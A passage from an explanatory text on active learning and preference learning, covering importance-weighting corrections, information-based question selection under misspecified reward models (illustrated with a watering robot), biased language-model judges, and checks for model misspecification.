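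The robot can apply the same idea by weighting its queries at 0.25 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and those at 1 by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This restores the slope of 1.08, but the robot still wrongly predicts a value of 1.08 for a full tank and would still choose a full tank if the decision were its own. Weighting finds the best hypothesis in the space for a given set of cases, but it can't add one that the designer left out.

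Weighting also can't make up for queries the robot never makes. If the robot has no chance of trying a quarter of a tank, no weight can represent those days. Small chances also cause trouble, because an example whose label the system requests with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100 and can dominate the estimate. The correction holds on average over many possible runs, but any single run may be far off. *Active Learning with Importance Sampling* (2019) notes that the original method also can't pick freely from a pool of examples and assumes a finite set of hypotheses.

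Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth extend such corrections to a wider range of active learning methods in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). They find that removing the bias helps simple models such as linear regression but can make neural networks worse. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) separates two effects that may explain this. Choosing unusual examples distorts a system's estimate of its own error, and so does measuring that error on its training examples. A flexible network can fit those examples so closely that its error looks too low. Extra weight on difficult examples can partly offset this, but the correction removes that benefit.

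### Choosing questions about preferences

Systems that learn a person's preferences often ask which of two options the person likes better. Many choose the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the reward function, but they calculate this within their own hypothesis space. For the watering robot, the information a query at *x* gives about the slope is proportional to *x*², so a full tank looks 16 times as informative as a quarter of a tank. A robot that always asks the question it rates most informative will ask only about full tanks and become certain that watering is worthless.

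Choosing questions well can reduce how many a robot must ask to learn a person's preferences, but learning can still stall if the robot's model is too simple to fit them. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compares ways of choosing questions in simulation. Reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 answers with random questions, 563 with questions chosen by expected information, and 413 with a method that looked for questions near the boundary of the person's preferences. These figures depend on a reward model flexible enough to fit the person. With a linear model, the best of the three methods stalled above 10% error, while a more flexible model continued to improve.

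*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) deals with features that earlier data left unclear. Its method allows for people ignoring some features when they answer, and favours questions that compare options differing in the unclear ones. The answers can settle how much a listed feature matters, but a feature missing from the list has no weight to learn, so the calculation gives the system no reason to ask about it.

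The model of the person who answers can also be wrong. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers language models that stand in for human judges. Suppose a judge's probability of favouring the longer reply is 0.1 too high in one kind of comparison and 0.1 too low in another. If both kinds are equally common, the errors cancel. If the system takes 80% of its questions from the first kind because they look more informative, the net error is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. A judge that passed a calibration test can therefore mislead a system that chooses its own questions.

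Du and colleagues estimate the judge's bias and the human preferences together, and choose comparisons that help tell the two apart. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different chatbots, this reduced the average loss from the resulting policy by 29.1% relative to a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons. The method needs some trusted human answers and a description of how the judge might be biased. If the judge has a kind of bias missing from that description, the original problem returns.

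A designer therefore has to decide how much to assume about human feedback. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that a stricter model of that feedback leaves fewer reward functions that fit the data. This reduces the error the designer can measure, but the stricter model may be wrong, which risks a larger error that the designer can't measure.

One safeguard is to reserve some queries for checking the model. If the watering robot's model were right, it would learn the same slope wherever it queried. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, 16 queries at 0.25 and 16 at 1 would give slopes of about 3 and 0, a difference of nearly six standard errors. But this check needs queries that the robot calculates to be uninformative, so the designer has to require them. Their location also matters. If the robot's space contained every curve that never falls,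 queries at or below half a tank could never reveal the mistake, because more water is better up to that point.
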